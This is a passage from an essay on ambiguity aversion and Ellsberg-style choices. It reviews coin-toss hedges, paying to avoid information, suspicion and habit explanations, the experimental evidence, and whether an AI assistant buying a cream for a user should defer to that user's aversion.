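This argument assumes only that a person shouldn't take a bet when another gives a better chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The maxmin rule and the smooth model both satisfy that condition. The argument doesn't use the sure-thing principle, which defenders of the aversion already reject. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows more generally that someone who follows the statistician Abraham Wald's approach to decisions always chooses as if maximising subjective expected utility, even if their preferences don't fit that model.

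A coin makes trouble in the three-colour urn too. Suppose it decides which of the player's two choices will count. The usual Ellsberg choices then amount to a bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black-or-yellow if it lands tails. The opposite choices amount to black on heads and red-or-yellow on tails. Whichever ball comes out, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give a 50 percent chance. The player prefers each half of the first package to the matching half of the second, and yet the packages are equally good. (Experimenters who pay people for one randomly chosen decision may supply this hedge by accident, and about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects studied by Baillon (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, seem to have treated their choices as a single problem.)

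Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that people may still bet on white because they don't think of the coin, don't follow the reasoning, don't have a coin, or can't commit to the result. An assistant could deal with most of this by explaining the hedge and generating a random number, but commitment is harder. If the coin lands heads, the player is supposed to bet on green at unknown odds, and the 49 percent bet on white looks better again. They could toss the coin a second time, but the same thing would happen, and they might well end up betting on white.

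Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds two further problems. First, the player may have no choice for a coin to settle. Ellsberg noted that his questions never let the player choose both an urn and a colour freely, and he accepted that a coin might change people's choices if they did. Second, a player can think about the toss in two ways. Whether the ball is green or yellow, the toss wins half the time. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, the player is left with a bet on one colour at unknown odds. Saito regards both views as legitimate.

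His model gives a weight $\delta$ to the first view and $1-\delta$ to the second. Take a maxmin player who thinks the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 green balls. This player values a bet on either colour alone as a 40 percent chance, so the toss is worth $0.5\delta + 0.4(1-\delta)$. That is more than 0.49 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9, so a player who is only fairly sure that the coin removes the ambiguity would still bet on white.

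If the coin and the ball are independent, the order doesn't seem to matter, since the chance of winning is 50 percent either way. But it matters a great deal if somebody can change the urn after seeing the coin. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out that the usual mathematical framework assumes the ambiguous event comes first, which they find too restrictive. In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) model a player who believes that nature settles part of the uncertainty before the player moves and the rest afterwards, so tossing a coin may remove only some of the ambiguity.

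The commitment reply is weaker for someone who has an assistant, because the user can agree to the toss in advance and let the assistant toss the coin, place the bet and report only whether it won. (Some people in the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues bet on white even when a third party would do all this for them.) So an assistant should probably offer the hedge when it is available. The hedge corrects the bet on white, but it doesn't make the aversion itself an error. The coin is useful to people because they dislike unknown odds. A player who thinks green and yellow equally likely gains nothing from it, since either colour already looks like a 50 percent chance.

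The hedge is also rarely available outside the laboratory, because it needs two options whose unknown chances offset each other. Suppose exactly one of two pharmacies has a cream in stock, nobody knows which, and the user has time for one trip. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 50 percent chance of finding the cream, which beats a third pharmacy that has it 49 percent of the time. In the choice between the two creams, the chances don't offset each other. Tossing a coin between the older cream, at 49 percent, and the newer one, at 35 to 75 percent, gives a chance between 42 and 62 percent, so a maxmin user would still want the older cream.

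### Paying not to find out

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that anyone who accepts Ellsberg choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Their test of rationality is much like Gilboa's, except that the analysis must also cover how the person would respond to new information.

In the three-colour urn with a $90 prize, consider a maxmin player who thinks every mix of black and yellow is possible. If utility is linear in money, the player values each bet at its lowest expected payout. Black-or-yellow has a known two-thirds chance of winning, so it is worth $60. Red-or-yellow could have as little as a one-third chance, so it is worth $30, and the player takes a ticket on black-or-yellow.

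Someone now draws a ball and, before showing it, announces whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, both tickets pay. If it isn't, the player may swap the ticket for one on red-or-yellow. Suppose the ball isn't yellow. The player revises each probability assignment in the set by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of evidence. If the urn holds $b$ black balls, the new chances are

$$P(\text{black}) = \frac{b}{30+b}, \qquad P(\text{red}) = \frac{30}{30+b}$$

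As $b$ goes from 0 to 60, the chance of black goes from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red falls from 1 to 1/3. The lowest values are now very different:

| Ticket | Value before the announcement | Value after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | $60 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $30 | $30 |

So the player swaps, because the odds on the black-or-yellow ticket are no longer known. They were known only because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones, and the yellow balls no longer count.

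Before the draw, a player who will swap on hearing "not yellow" effectively holds a ticket on red-or-yellow, worth $30, because they will win if the ball is yellow or red and lose if it is black. Without the announcement, the player keeps a ticket worth $60. A player who foresees this would therefore pay up to $30 to avoid hearing true, free information about the ball.

The same thing happens with a less extreme set of probabilities. If the player thinks there are between 20 and 40 black balls, red-or-yellow is worth $50 at the start. After "not yellow", the lowest chance of red is 30 in 70, about 43 percent, and the lowest chance of black is 20 in 50, or 40 percent. The player still swaps, and would pay up to $10 to avoid the news. A player with a single probability for each colour would never pay to avoid it, because free information can't lower the expected utility of someone who updates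 by Bayes' rule and can ignore what they hear.

A player who doesn't foresee the swap can do even worse. Such a player might have a choice between a free ticket that pays on red or yellow and a $1 ticket that pays on yellow and lets the holder pick red or black after hearing "not yellow". The player buys the $1 ticket, planning to pick black, but picks red after hearing the announcement. The player therefore ends up with the free ticket's payouts minus a dollar, whatever the ball's color.

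This matters for an assistant that looks things up. Suppose a third of rashes like the user's come from eczema, and the rest come from fungus or mites in an unknown proportion. One cream clears up fungus and mites, and another clears up eczema and mites. A free test shows whether the cause is mites. Without the test, the first cream has a known two-thirds chance of working, so a maxmin user prefers it. If the test rules out mites, the first cream might have no chance of working, so the user switches to the second. An assistant that applied the user's maxmin rule and foresaw the switch would skip the test to keep the known two-thirds chance. The user would see only that the assistant had ordered a cream without running a free test.

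Many searches cause no such trouble. In the original case, a trial that revealed exactly how well the newer cream works could only help, since the user could always go back to the older cream. But a maxmin user might not value even this trial. If the set includes the possibility that the newer cream certainly works for 35 percent of people, then in the worst case the trial confirms this, the user stays with the older cream, and the search has gained nothing. A user who maximises expected utility and thinks 35 and 75 percent equally likely would value the trial, because ordering the newer cream now gives a 55 percent chance of success, while waiting for the trial gives a 62 percent chance on average. So an assistant that learned the maxmin rule might do too little research even when it had no reason to avoid it.

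### What each way out costs

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a comment on the critique, Siniscalchi accepts the calculations but denies that they are embarrassing. Savage's theory has two convenient properties. People carry out the plans they made (dynamic consistency), and their later choices depend only on what can still happen (consequentialism). Together these properties imply the sure-thing principle, so a theory that allows every kind of ambiguity aversion has to give up at least one. Siniscalchi thinks the choice between them is a matter of the theorist's taste.

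He would give up dynamic consistency and have people plan ahead. The player pays to avoid the announcement because they know they would swap tickets after hearing it and want to stop themselves, not because they dislike information as such. If they could commit to keeping black-or-yellow, the announcement would do no harm.

He changes the example to show that such a player can value information. Suppose that without the announcement the player can bet only on red-or-yellow or on black alone. With the announcement, the player collects the prize if the ball is yellow, and otherwise chooses between red and black. A player who can commit in advance to choosing black then has the equivalent of a bet on black-or-yellow, which wasn't available before. In the $90 version, this raises the value of the player's position from $30 to $60. A player who can't commit will choose red after hearing that the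 ball isn't yellow, so the announcement is worth nothing. People who plan ahead but can't commit will therefore waste some useful information and pay to avoid some of the rest.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is dealing with a craving that no argument will remove, whereas the player devised a way of valuing bets to think clearly about uncertainty and can change it if they don't like where it leads. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study the preferences people have after reconsidering them for as long as they want. If somebody has done that and would still swap tickets, he sees no objective line between the urge to smoke and the inclination to choose red. This is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but it assumes that people will still have both preferences after they see the $30 calculation,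 and some probably won't.

The player could instead stick to the original plan and keep black-or-yellow after hearing "not yellow". Then nobody has to pay to avoid news, but choices come to depend on things that can no longer happen. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with a sunk cost. If the prize is raised to $90, a player choosing between red and black should be willing to pay up to $30 to have yellow win as well. The player therefore pays a $27 fee and plans to choose black, but turns down a $33 fee and plans to choose red. In both cases the player then learns that the ball isn't yellow, and has the same choice between red and black with the same information. A player who sticks to the plan will choose black in one case and red in the other, only because of the size of a fee that has already been spent or saved.

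Siniscalchi thinks the talk of sunk costs is partly rhetoric, and his objection has some merit. The fee only determines which plan was best at the start. The later difference in choice depends on whether yellow would have paid, and would exist even if the fee were zero. But a prize on yellow still affects the choice after everyone knows the ball isn't yellow.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating rules that make people stick to the plan in this way. In the urn example, the player who hears "not yellow" discards every mix with fewer than 15 black balls. The lowest possible chance is then 1/3 for both black and red, so the player is content to keep the original ticket. But the player has no evidence for discarding those mixes. An urn with 10 black balls would produce a ball that isn't yellow 40 times in 90. A player with no prize for yellow would discard no mixes after the same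 announcement.

Siniscalchi, who defends ambiguity aversion, finds this kind of rule troubling too. Suppose everyone knows that the urn has at most 30 black balls. Under one such rule, a player who would have been paid for a yellow ball can end up certain that there are exactly 30 black balls, while a player who wouldn't have been paid still thinks there may be anywhere from 0 to 30. Both players have the same information about the urn, and ambiguity is supposed to depend on information.

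Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoid these problems by restricting which announcements their theory covers. Their condition allows someone to reveal the ball's exact colour, or whether it is red, but not whether it is yellow. Covering that case would require the player's set of probabilities to include 1/9 for red, even though the player knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that there is nothing odd about learning that a ball isn't yellow, and that a theory of rational choice should cover that situation. The objection also applies to an AI assistant, because it can't choose what information it receives.

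If an assistant adopts a user's ambiguity aversion, sticking to the plan seems the least bad of these options. The assistant can run the mite test, tell the user the result, and order the cream that had a known two-thirds chance of working at the outset, so it never has a reason to avoid learning the result. But the user may read that the cause isn't mites and ask for the other cream. The assistant must then either switch creams, which makes the commitment worthless, or follow the earlier plan against the wishes of the person who has the rash.

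A defender of ambiguity aversion can grant that every option has drawbacks and still deny that this settles the matter. Gilboa and colleagues compare Savage's axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally. Someone who gives money to one beggar, but can't give it to everyone equally poor, breaks that principle without obviously doing wrong. Most people accept such compromises in morality, and Gilboa and colleagues think they should accept them in rationality too. The comparison is strongest when the alternative to ambiguity aversion is making up a probability. It is weaker for the user with the mite test, who could have had a free diagnosis.

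### A habit from rigged games

The critics' other main argument is that ambiguity aversion is a habit people learn from rigged games and misapply to urns that nobody has rigged. Al-Najjar and Weinstein take part of this argument from the game theorist Roger Myerson, who observed that people usually offer bets only when they have some special information, much as a used-car seller knows more about the car than the buyer does. An experimenter can promise that nobody has rigged the urn, but the situation is so unusual that people may respond as they would in the more familiar one, where the person offering the bet knows more than they do.

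Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts on LessWrong as So8res, made a similar point in 2014 using the example of a tennis match. A spectator knows that one player is much better than the other, but not which one, and so should give each a 50 percent chance of winning. If a bookmaker then offers even odds on one of them, the spectator should conclude that this player is probably the worse one and refuse the bet. This refusal looks like ambiguity aversion, but it follows from ordinary expected utility maximization.

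Suspicion can also produce the full Ellsberg pattern. An opponent who fills the urn after learning which bets are on offer will put in no black balls when the player might bet on black, and 60 when the player might bet on red-or-yellow. Red and black-or-yellow are then the right choices. But this works only if the opponent refills the urn between the two choices. If the contents stay the same, no single belief about the number of black balls justifies both choices, however suspicious the player is. So suspicion explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's original problem only if people don't really believe the urn is fixed, or if they are following a habit without thinking.

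Al-Najjar and Weinstein prefer the second explanation, and cite an experiment that the economist Yoram Halevy published in 2007. Some of his questions involved two-stage lotteries with known odds at each stage, where finding the overall chance takes a little multiplication. Of the people who handled these correctly, 96 percent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 percent of those who didn't were averse to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein infer that sharper people are better at noticing when a habit doesn't apply. Trouble with probabilities would explain the result at least as well, and Kuzmics and colleagues note that a 2015 experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui and others found a much weaker link between handling such lotteries correctly and being indifferent to ambiguity.

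Nearly everyone has bought something from a person who knew more about it, so a habit learned that way should be widespread. This weakens Siniscalchi's objection, which doubts that so many people, in several countries and of different ages and backgrounds, could all be misapplying a rule of thumb or suffering from paranoia. His stronger objection is that some experimenters have tried to rule out suspicion. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also admit that the basic urn experiments can't distinguish a misapplied habit from a taste, because both predict the same choices.

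If ambiguity aversion is a taste, an assistant should apply it no matter who is on the other side of a deal, but if it is a habit, the assistant should check whether the other side knows more. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who thinks investors are too cautious when the seller is as ignorant as they are, and not cautious enough when the seller is better informed. An assistant that learned one fixed level of caution from such an investor would repeat both mistakes.

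### Sir Percy's two bets

Soares also argued directly against the maxmin rule, in a dialogue with a friend he calls Sir Percy. A coin may be weighted, and Percy will say only that its chance of landing heads is between 40 and 60 percent. He can bet on heads, winning 60 cents if he is right and losing 50 if he is wrong. He can also bet on tails on the same terms.

If the chance of heads is only 40 percent, the bet on heads loses 6 cents on average, since $0.4 \times 60 - 0.6 \times 50 = -6$. The bet on tails has the same worst case, so Percy turns down each bet when he considers it alone. Someone who maximises expected utility will always want at least one of them, because heads is worth betting on if its chance is above about 45 percent, and tails is if the chance of heads is below about 55 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, either bet gains 5 cents on average. Soares therefore objects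 that Percy is passing up profitable bets.

Percy replies that he would take both bets together, since one would win 60 cents and the other would lose 50, leaving him a sure 10 cents ahead. Soares finds this unconvincing because opportunities often pass before the next one arrives, so a person who turns down each one never gets to combine them. He also suspects that Percy is calling the wrong thing "utility", because he doesn't see what it could mean to expect more utility from one option and still prefer the other.

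The second complaint assumes that Percy has a probability for heads, which he would need in order to expect more utility from a bet, and he denies having one. He can also make more money than the dialogue suggests. If he knows that both bets are coming, he can plan to take both, and once he holds the first, the second guarantees him a profit. If he may take only one, he can use the Raiffa hedge and toss a fair coin of his own to choose between heads and tails. This gives him an even chance of winning 60 cents or losing 50, an average gain of 5 cents however the other coin is weighted. Percy's rule costs him money only when he is offered a single bet and doesn't expect an offsetting one, which is also when he has most reason to wonder why someone is offering it.

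Soares thinks somebody could design a rational agent that disliked ambiguity, but he attributes humans' apparent aversion largely to suspicion, risk aversion and loss aversion (the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains). Suspicion is compatible with expected utility, and he thinks people should try to reduce whatever part of the aversion comes from a bias. These explanations are plausible, but he offers no measurements, and risk aversion can't explain Ellsberg choices.

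His question about getting rich applies more strongly to an assistant than to Percy, because an assistant makes many small decisions. Suppose it makes a thousand purchases like the cream, in which the familiar product works 49 percent of the time and the best estimate for the newer one is 55 percent. If the estimates are right on average, an assistant that always buys the newer product will get about 60 more successes. Some of the newer products will do badly, but others will do better than expected. The maxmin rule would do better over the whole thousand only if the errors were mostly in the same direction.

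Small studies sometimes exaggerate how well newer products work. If they usually do, and the newer products really work 45 percent of the time, the same assistant will get about 40 fewer successes than if it had always bought the familiar one. Calling the user's caution a bias would then be wrong, even if the user couldn't explain it. An assistant with a long record of purchases can check whether the early estimates were exaggerated by comparing them with how the products turned out.

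## The case for treating it as a response to missing information

A third view treats ambiguity aversion as a rule of thumb for people with limited knowledge and time. It usually serves them well, but they don't want it for its own sake, and the reasons for it can disappear. Some users are cautious about unknown odds and turn out to be right but can't say why, so it seems odd to call their caution a considered value and unfair to call it a mistake.

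*Ambiguity and rationality* (Frisch and Baron, 1988) defines ambiguity as the experience of missing information that is relevant to a prediction. People betting on an urn of unknown contents feel that they lack a fact they ought to have, whereas people betting on a fair coin don't feel this, even though they don't know how it will land. Frisch and Baron think people have several rational reasons to let this feeling affect their choices. They also think expected utility remains a valid standard, because it only prescribes the best decision given what a person knows.

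### When the other side knows more

Distrust is often correct outside the laboratory, though critics call it a misplaced habit inside it. The economist Stephen Morris pointed out in 1997 that even people who maximise expected utility should ask for better terms when the other side may have private information.

Suppose an urn of 100 red and black balls holds either 25 or 75 red ones, with equal probability, and a stranger offers an even-money bet on red. The stranger knows the contents with probability $q$. A stranger who knows will offer only the colour that is likely to lose, and one who doesn't know will pick a colour at random. By Bayes' rule, the player's chance of winning is

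$$0.5 - 0.25q$$

The same is true if the stranger offers black. For any $q$ above zero, the player should turn down either bet, just as Soares's tennis spectator should. How cautious to be depends on $q$. With the creams, $q$ is high if the maker of the newer cream chose which studies to publish, and low if a public hospital ran them all.

If this kind of distrust explains Ellsberg choices, those choices should disappear when nobody has an advantage. Chen (2024) tested this in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* by having participants create the unknown odds for one another. In Zurich, 418 people each sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. They then valued bets on a fair coin and bets on which symbol most of the others had sent. In 14 of 16 sessions, they favoured the bets on symbols. In a second experiment, participants bet on a symbol drawn from an urn of the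 others' choices, and they again favoured the unknown odds.

This reversal may have occurred because the participants thought they could guess what the others would choose. In the first experiment, they tended to bet on the symbol they themselves had sent. In one session of the second, 60 percent sent the same arrow, so anyone who guessed the popular arrow had a better chance of winning than a coin toss would give. Chen accepts that the participants may still have been slightly averse to ambiguity, but that this was outweighed by what looked like better odds.

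### When finding out is cheap

Unknown odds may also mean there is something worth finding out. For the user who thinks the newer cream is equally likely to have a success rate of 35 or 75 percent, knowing the result of a decisive trial would raise the chance of clear skin by seven percentage points. If clear skin is worth $50 to the user, that result is worth $3.50, which justifies a quick question to a pharmacist but not an afternoon in a medical library. If the range is 50 to 60 percent, the result is worth nothing, because the user would still choose the newer cream over the older one, which works for 49 percent of people.

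It makes sense to pause when the range is wide enough to change the decision, but someone can pause without preferring the older cream. A person who buys the older cream this week and plans to ask about the newer one later has the same purchase record as a person who will never try the newer one.

Dennison (2023), in *Making Decisions with Limited Information*, found some evidence that people treat ambiguity as something to learn about. In an online experiment, 298 people first saw how the odds in a set of lotteries varied, and then bet on lotteries whose odds were hidden. Feedback changed their choices more when the odds they had seen were widely spread. They also chose the hidden lotteries *more* often in that case, which is hard to explain by the maxmin rule or by a simple dislike of uncertainty. (A pilot study had found the opposite preference, so this second result is shaky.)

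Some defenders of this view think the debate about ambiguity aversion mixes up two meanings of "rational". An ideally rational agent, who can think for as long as necessary, would give every event a single probability and wouldn't be averse to ambiguity. A boundedly rational agent has to limit how much it thinks, so avoiding ambiguity is a useful heuristic, particularly when other people may have designed the situation to exploit its mistakes. It can also sensibly use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Knowing that an event has a 10 to 20 percent chance is enough for many decisions, and the agent can save its effort for those that need a more precise estimate.

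People who know what the ideal agent would do can still go wrong by copying it, as an example from tax theory shows. With perfect information and fully rational taxpayers, the best tax schedule has a marginal rate of zero at the very top, because a tax on the highest earner's last dollar discourages work and there is nobody with a higher income to collect it from. A government that knows this but can't work out the rest of the schedule gains little by setting a zero rate somewhere, and may well put it in the wrong place. Similarly, a user who makes up a single success rate for the newer cream resembles the ideal agent in one respect but ignores how thin the evidence is.

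This defence works better for the user than for the assistant. The user has other things to do, but an assistant can read all the studies on both creams in a minute or so. It should usually read them before treating the user's hesitation as a reason to buy the older one.

### When something reminds people of what they don't know

In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995), Fox and Tversky proposed that people avoid unknown odds mainly when they compare those odds with something they understand better, or themselves with someone better informed. When people consider an uncertain bet on its own, they judge how likely it is to win and pay little attention to how good their evidence is.

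In one study, 141 Stanford undergraduates said how much they would pay for a ticket that might win $100 on the draw of a poker chip. One group priced a ticket for a bag with 50 red and 50 black chips, another priced a ticket for a bag with 100 red and black chips in unknown proportion, and a third priced both. The groups that saw only one bag gave nearly the same average price, but the students who saw both would pay over $9 more for the known bag.

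Other researchers have had mixed results with this. Chow and Sarin, in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001), found that the gap shrank without a comparison but didn't disappear. Dolan and Jones, in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, tested 93 people and found no support for the hypothesis. Arlo-Costa and Helzner, in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (2005), asked 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University to price tickets that might win $55. The gap was still large even though each student's first question was about only one bag.

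| Average price | Known bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and Tversky, one bag only | $17.94 | $18.42 |
| Fox and Tversky, both bags | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| Arlo-Costa and Helzner, one bag only, first pair of groups | $15.33 | $5.42 |
| Arlo-Costa and Helzner, one bag only, second pair of groups | $13.65 | $6.40 |

Later questions in the Carnegie Mellon survey did prompt students to compare the two bags. In the first pair of groups, students who had started with the known bag would pay only about $6.70 once the chip had an 80 percent chance of coming from the unknown one. That is close to the $5.42 that other students had offered for the unknown bag on its own. The researchers gave each version of the survey to whole classes, so differences between classes may explain some of the gap. Fox and Tversky could also say that students who see only one bag may imagine a 50-50 bag to compare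 it with. That is quite possible, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute. The safest reading is that comparison strengthens the aversion but is not its only cause.

*Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) reviews other evidence that people dislike betting when they feel ignorant. In a 1991 study by Heath and Tversky, students who knew about football but not politics preferred betting on their football predictions to betting on chance events they considered equally likely, but preferred the chance events to their political predictions. Students who knew about politics but not football did the reverse. In another experiment, people would pay more to bet on which of two apples had more seeds before the apples were cut open than after someone else had counted the seeds without telling them the result.

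Fox and colleagues compared a bet on the colour of one ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of colours with a bet on which colour made up most of the urn. For someone with no reason to favour either colour, each bet has a 50 percent chance. Ambiguity-averse people preferred the draw, apparently because it depended partly on luck, whereas the majority colour was a fact they could in principle have known. Some people who knew little about what they were betting on even accepted a lower chance of winning so that luck would play a part. This counts against the idea that the aversion is a sensible rule, because a lower chance of winning is worse however little time or knowledge someone has. The choice makes more sense if people want to avoid blame, since losing through ignorance is more embarrassing than losing through bad luck.

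Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein offer a different explanation in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*. A bet draws attention to questions a person can't answer, and people avoid the bet if those questions are unpleasant to think about. The theory also predicts that people will seek ambiguity when they enjoy thinking about the questions.

When an assistant lists the two creams side by side, with a note on the evidence for each, the comparison strengthens the user's ambiguity aversion. A user who saw only the newer cream might buy it without hesitating. But hiding how weak its evidence is isn't a good solution, because the user has good reason to want to know.

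### Nehring's case for robustness

The economist Klaus Nehring agrees that ambiguity is a real lack of knowledge, but doesn't think an ideal reasoner would always replace it with one probability. He thinks people with poor evidence should suspend judgment among all the reasonable probability assignments. One option is then better than another only if it does better under every assignment, as in Gilboa's objective standard. When neither option passes this test, *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) recommends a *robust* choice, which gives due weight to each reasonable assignment and avoids being arbitrary.

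He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager in which many jealous gods might exist. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. Following a particular faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if there is none. The evidence for each god is equally poor, so a person drawn to religion might pick one of the $m$ faiths at random. If some god exists, the expected value of doing this is

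$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot 9 + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot(-11) = -11 + \frac{20}{m}$$

With more than 20 faiths, this is below −10, so picking at random is worse than a secular life whether or not a god exists. Choosing a faith by the colour of its priests' robes is no less arbitrary. Nehring concludes that the person has no sound reason to choose any of the faiths.

He had earlier proposed tossing a fair coin when two options can't be ranked. An assistant following this rule would toss a coin between the creams if the range for the newer one were 35 to 75 percent, but would order the newer one if the range were 50 to 60 percent.

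Under this approach, a choice can depend on which other options are available. If a government banned all faiths but one, the argument against picking among them would no longer apply, and a person following Nehring's rule would toss a coin between that faith and a secular life. Standard theory forbids this because it holds that removing options nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. Nehring replies that this kind of consistency applies to judgments about which option is *best*, while robustness concerns which choice a person can best support given the alternatives.

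Nehring shows that people who insist on consistency anyway, and settle every unranked choice by their dislike of ambiguity, end up with the maxmin rule. He calls this "semi-rational". The rule responds to real gaps in the evidence, but it gives all the weight to the least favourable probability assignment, which is only one of many reasonable ones.

A coin toss between the creams is hard to accept. The newer cream could be as much as 26 percentage points better than the older one or as much as 14 points worse, and this difference has no effect under the rule. Nehring answers that anyone who finds the difference decisive can prefer the newer cream. On his account, though, that preference amounts to ruling out every success rate below 49 percent, which is a lot to believe only because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. He also admits that robust choice takes daunting calculations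 and more detachment than most people have. An assistant could do the calculations, but its user might still object to having a cream chosen by coin toss.

### Whose information counts

If the aversion is a response to missing information, the assistant has to decide whose information to use. Suppose a further trial narrows the range for the newer cream from 35–75 percent to 50–60 percent, and the assistant has read it but the user hasn't. The assistant would still choose the older cream if it applied the maxmin rule to the user's information, but would choose the newer one if it applied the rule to its own.

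The assistant should use its own information and the user's attitude to ambiguity, which the smooth model already treats separately. The user was avoiding the newer cream because evidence about it was missing, and the trial has supplied most of that evidence. If the assistant ordered the older cream, it would preserve the user's ignorance as well as their caution. With the trial's results taken into account, the same level of caution leads to buying the newer cream.

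Better information can also make a cautious user's assistant more conservative. The user may have read only the packet, which gives a range of 50 to 60 percent, while the assistant knows about conflicting studies that widen the range to 35 to 75 percent. The same maxmin attitude then leads the assistant to order the older cream, even though the user would have bought the newer one.

Sometimes the user knows more, for instance about how their skin reacted to a similar product, so the assistant should combine this knowledge with its own. Trust is a harder problem. If the assistant knows more than the user and its maker earns a commission on the newer cream, the user has the usual reason to be wary of a better-informed party. A salesman could also claim to have read a trial that the user hasn't. The assistant can show the user the trial, but the user may have no time to read it, which is why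 they wanted an assistant.

### When there is nothing left to find out

The hardest test of the missing-information view is a choice with no opponent and no chance for anyone to learn more beforehand. Oechssler and Roomets created this situation with a machine in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (2014). Students hammered nails into a board without knowing what it was for. The experimenters then fitted the board into a frame, where rubber balls would bounce off the nails and fall into black or white bags. The number of balls in each colour of bag would determine the mix of blue and yellow marbles in an urn of 30, which also held nine green marbles for some students and 11 for others. Nobody, including the experimenters, could know the mix in advance. Each student chose once, between green and another colour that the experimenters had assigned, so the Raiffa hedge wasn't available.

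With nine green marbles, a student who has no reason to favour blue over yellow, or yellow over blue, should expect 10.5 of each and bet on either one rather than green. Yet Oechssler and Roomets estimated that around 40 percent of students were ambiguity averse, about the same share as in a control test in which a person had decided the mix, so the aversion persisted without an opponent. The average in 40 earlier urn experiments they surveyed was 57 percent, with individual results ranging from 8 to 93 percent.

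*Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* (Li, Fairley and Fenneman, 2024) reports a similar result with 233 students. It compared urns whose contents came from the experimenter, another participant, a lottery with known odds, or random numbers found in nature. Aversion didn't differ significantly among the four, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with about 58 students per group. The result for the urn filled by lottery is especially hard for the missing-information view to explain, because students could have calculated their exact chance of winning. However, they also made more inconsistent choices with this urn, which suggests that some found it confusing. The result for the urn filled by another participant casts doubt on Chen's explanation for the reversal in Zurich, because aversion should have dropped here too if removing the experimenter's advantage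 were enough.

Chen objects that Oechssler and Roomets told students the machine was meant to make the urn unpredictable, which may have encouraged the students to avoid it. That could explain some of the aversion in the experiment. Defenders of the missing-information view can also use Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation that people are misapplying a habit. This is plausible, but if it is right, the aversion is a mistake in these cases, and an assistant that knew there was no opponent and nothing to learn would have grounds to correct it. If the students simply dislike unknown odds, the missing-information view doesn't explain their choices.

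A user with a rash could be in the same position. Suppose nobody plans another trial of the newer cream, the assistant has found no sign of bias in the existing studies, and the user wants treatment today. The assistant explains all this, and the user still asks for the older cream. Missing information that someone could supply no longer explains the request, and the assistant still has to order something.

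## Whether someone acting for another should defer to their aversion

A proof that ambiguity aversion is rational wouldn't settle which cream the assistant should order. If it is also rational not to mind unknown odds, the user may choose either way, but an assistant choosing for the user has to know whose attitude to apply. A proof that the aversion is irrational wouldn't settle the matter either, because people are often entitled to have their own way even when they are wrong. A stockbroker who thinks a client's order is foolish may say so, but normally still places it.

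Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for risk, where everyone knows the probabilities. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022) gives the example of a patient with a life-threatening condition who can have one of two treatments. The first is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The second has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. On average, the second shortens life by less (1.8 years rather than 2), but a patient who values every year equally might still choose the first to avoid the chance of losing 18. A growing number of decision theorists think either choice is rational.

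Now someone else must choose for this patient, and knows how the patient feels about both years of life and risk. Thoma describes three plausible views about which attitude to risk should guide the choice. On the permissive view, the decision-maker may use any attitude that a rational person could have, including their own. Another view requires one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever the patient or the decision-maker thinks. On the deferential view, the decision-maker should use the patient's attitude.

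How people usually choose for others gives little guidance on whether to defer. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, who found that people's choices for others have little to do with what they predict those others would choose. People aren't consistently more cautious for others either. Thoma adds that deference is probably more binding on a proxy, who makes a choice that would ordinarily be the patient's, than on an official deciding which treatments to fund. An assistant ordering skin cream is plainly a proxy, so deference is probably more binding on it than on the official.

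### Being careful with other people

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that people choosing for someone else believe they must defer to that person's attitude to risk if they know it. One reason is that the attitude helps determine which gambles are in the person's interest, so the same treatment may be good for a cautious patient and bad for a risk-neutral one. When the attitude is unknown, Buchak would use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, because nobody could reasonably fault the decision-maker for taking too little risk.

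Luc Bovens, also a philosopher, disagrees about cases where the other person's attitude is known. He thinks it is perfectly reasonable to choose more conservatively for other people than they would for themselves, even if their own choices would be rational and fully informed. The decision-maker feels responsible for the result and may refuse to let certain things happen "on my watch".

Thoma finds this hard to interpret. If Bovens means that a bad outcome would distress the decision-maker, the decision-maker is no longer choosing purely for the patient. If he means that the decision-maker may choose which attitude to risk to apply, it isn't clear why they may choose only a more cautious one. This objection seems right, and it matters for commercial assistants. An AI company has its own reasons to fear bad outcomes, such as the risk of lawsuits, and most users would prefer that those reasons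 not affect which skin cream an assistant chooses for them.

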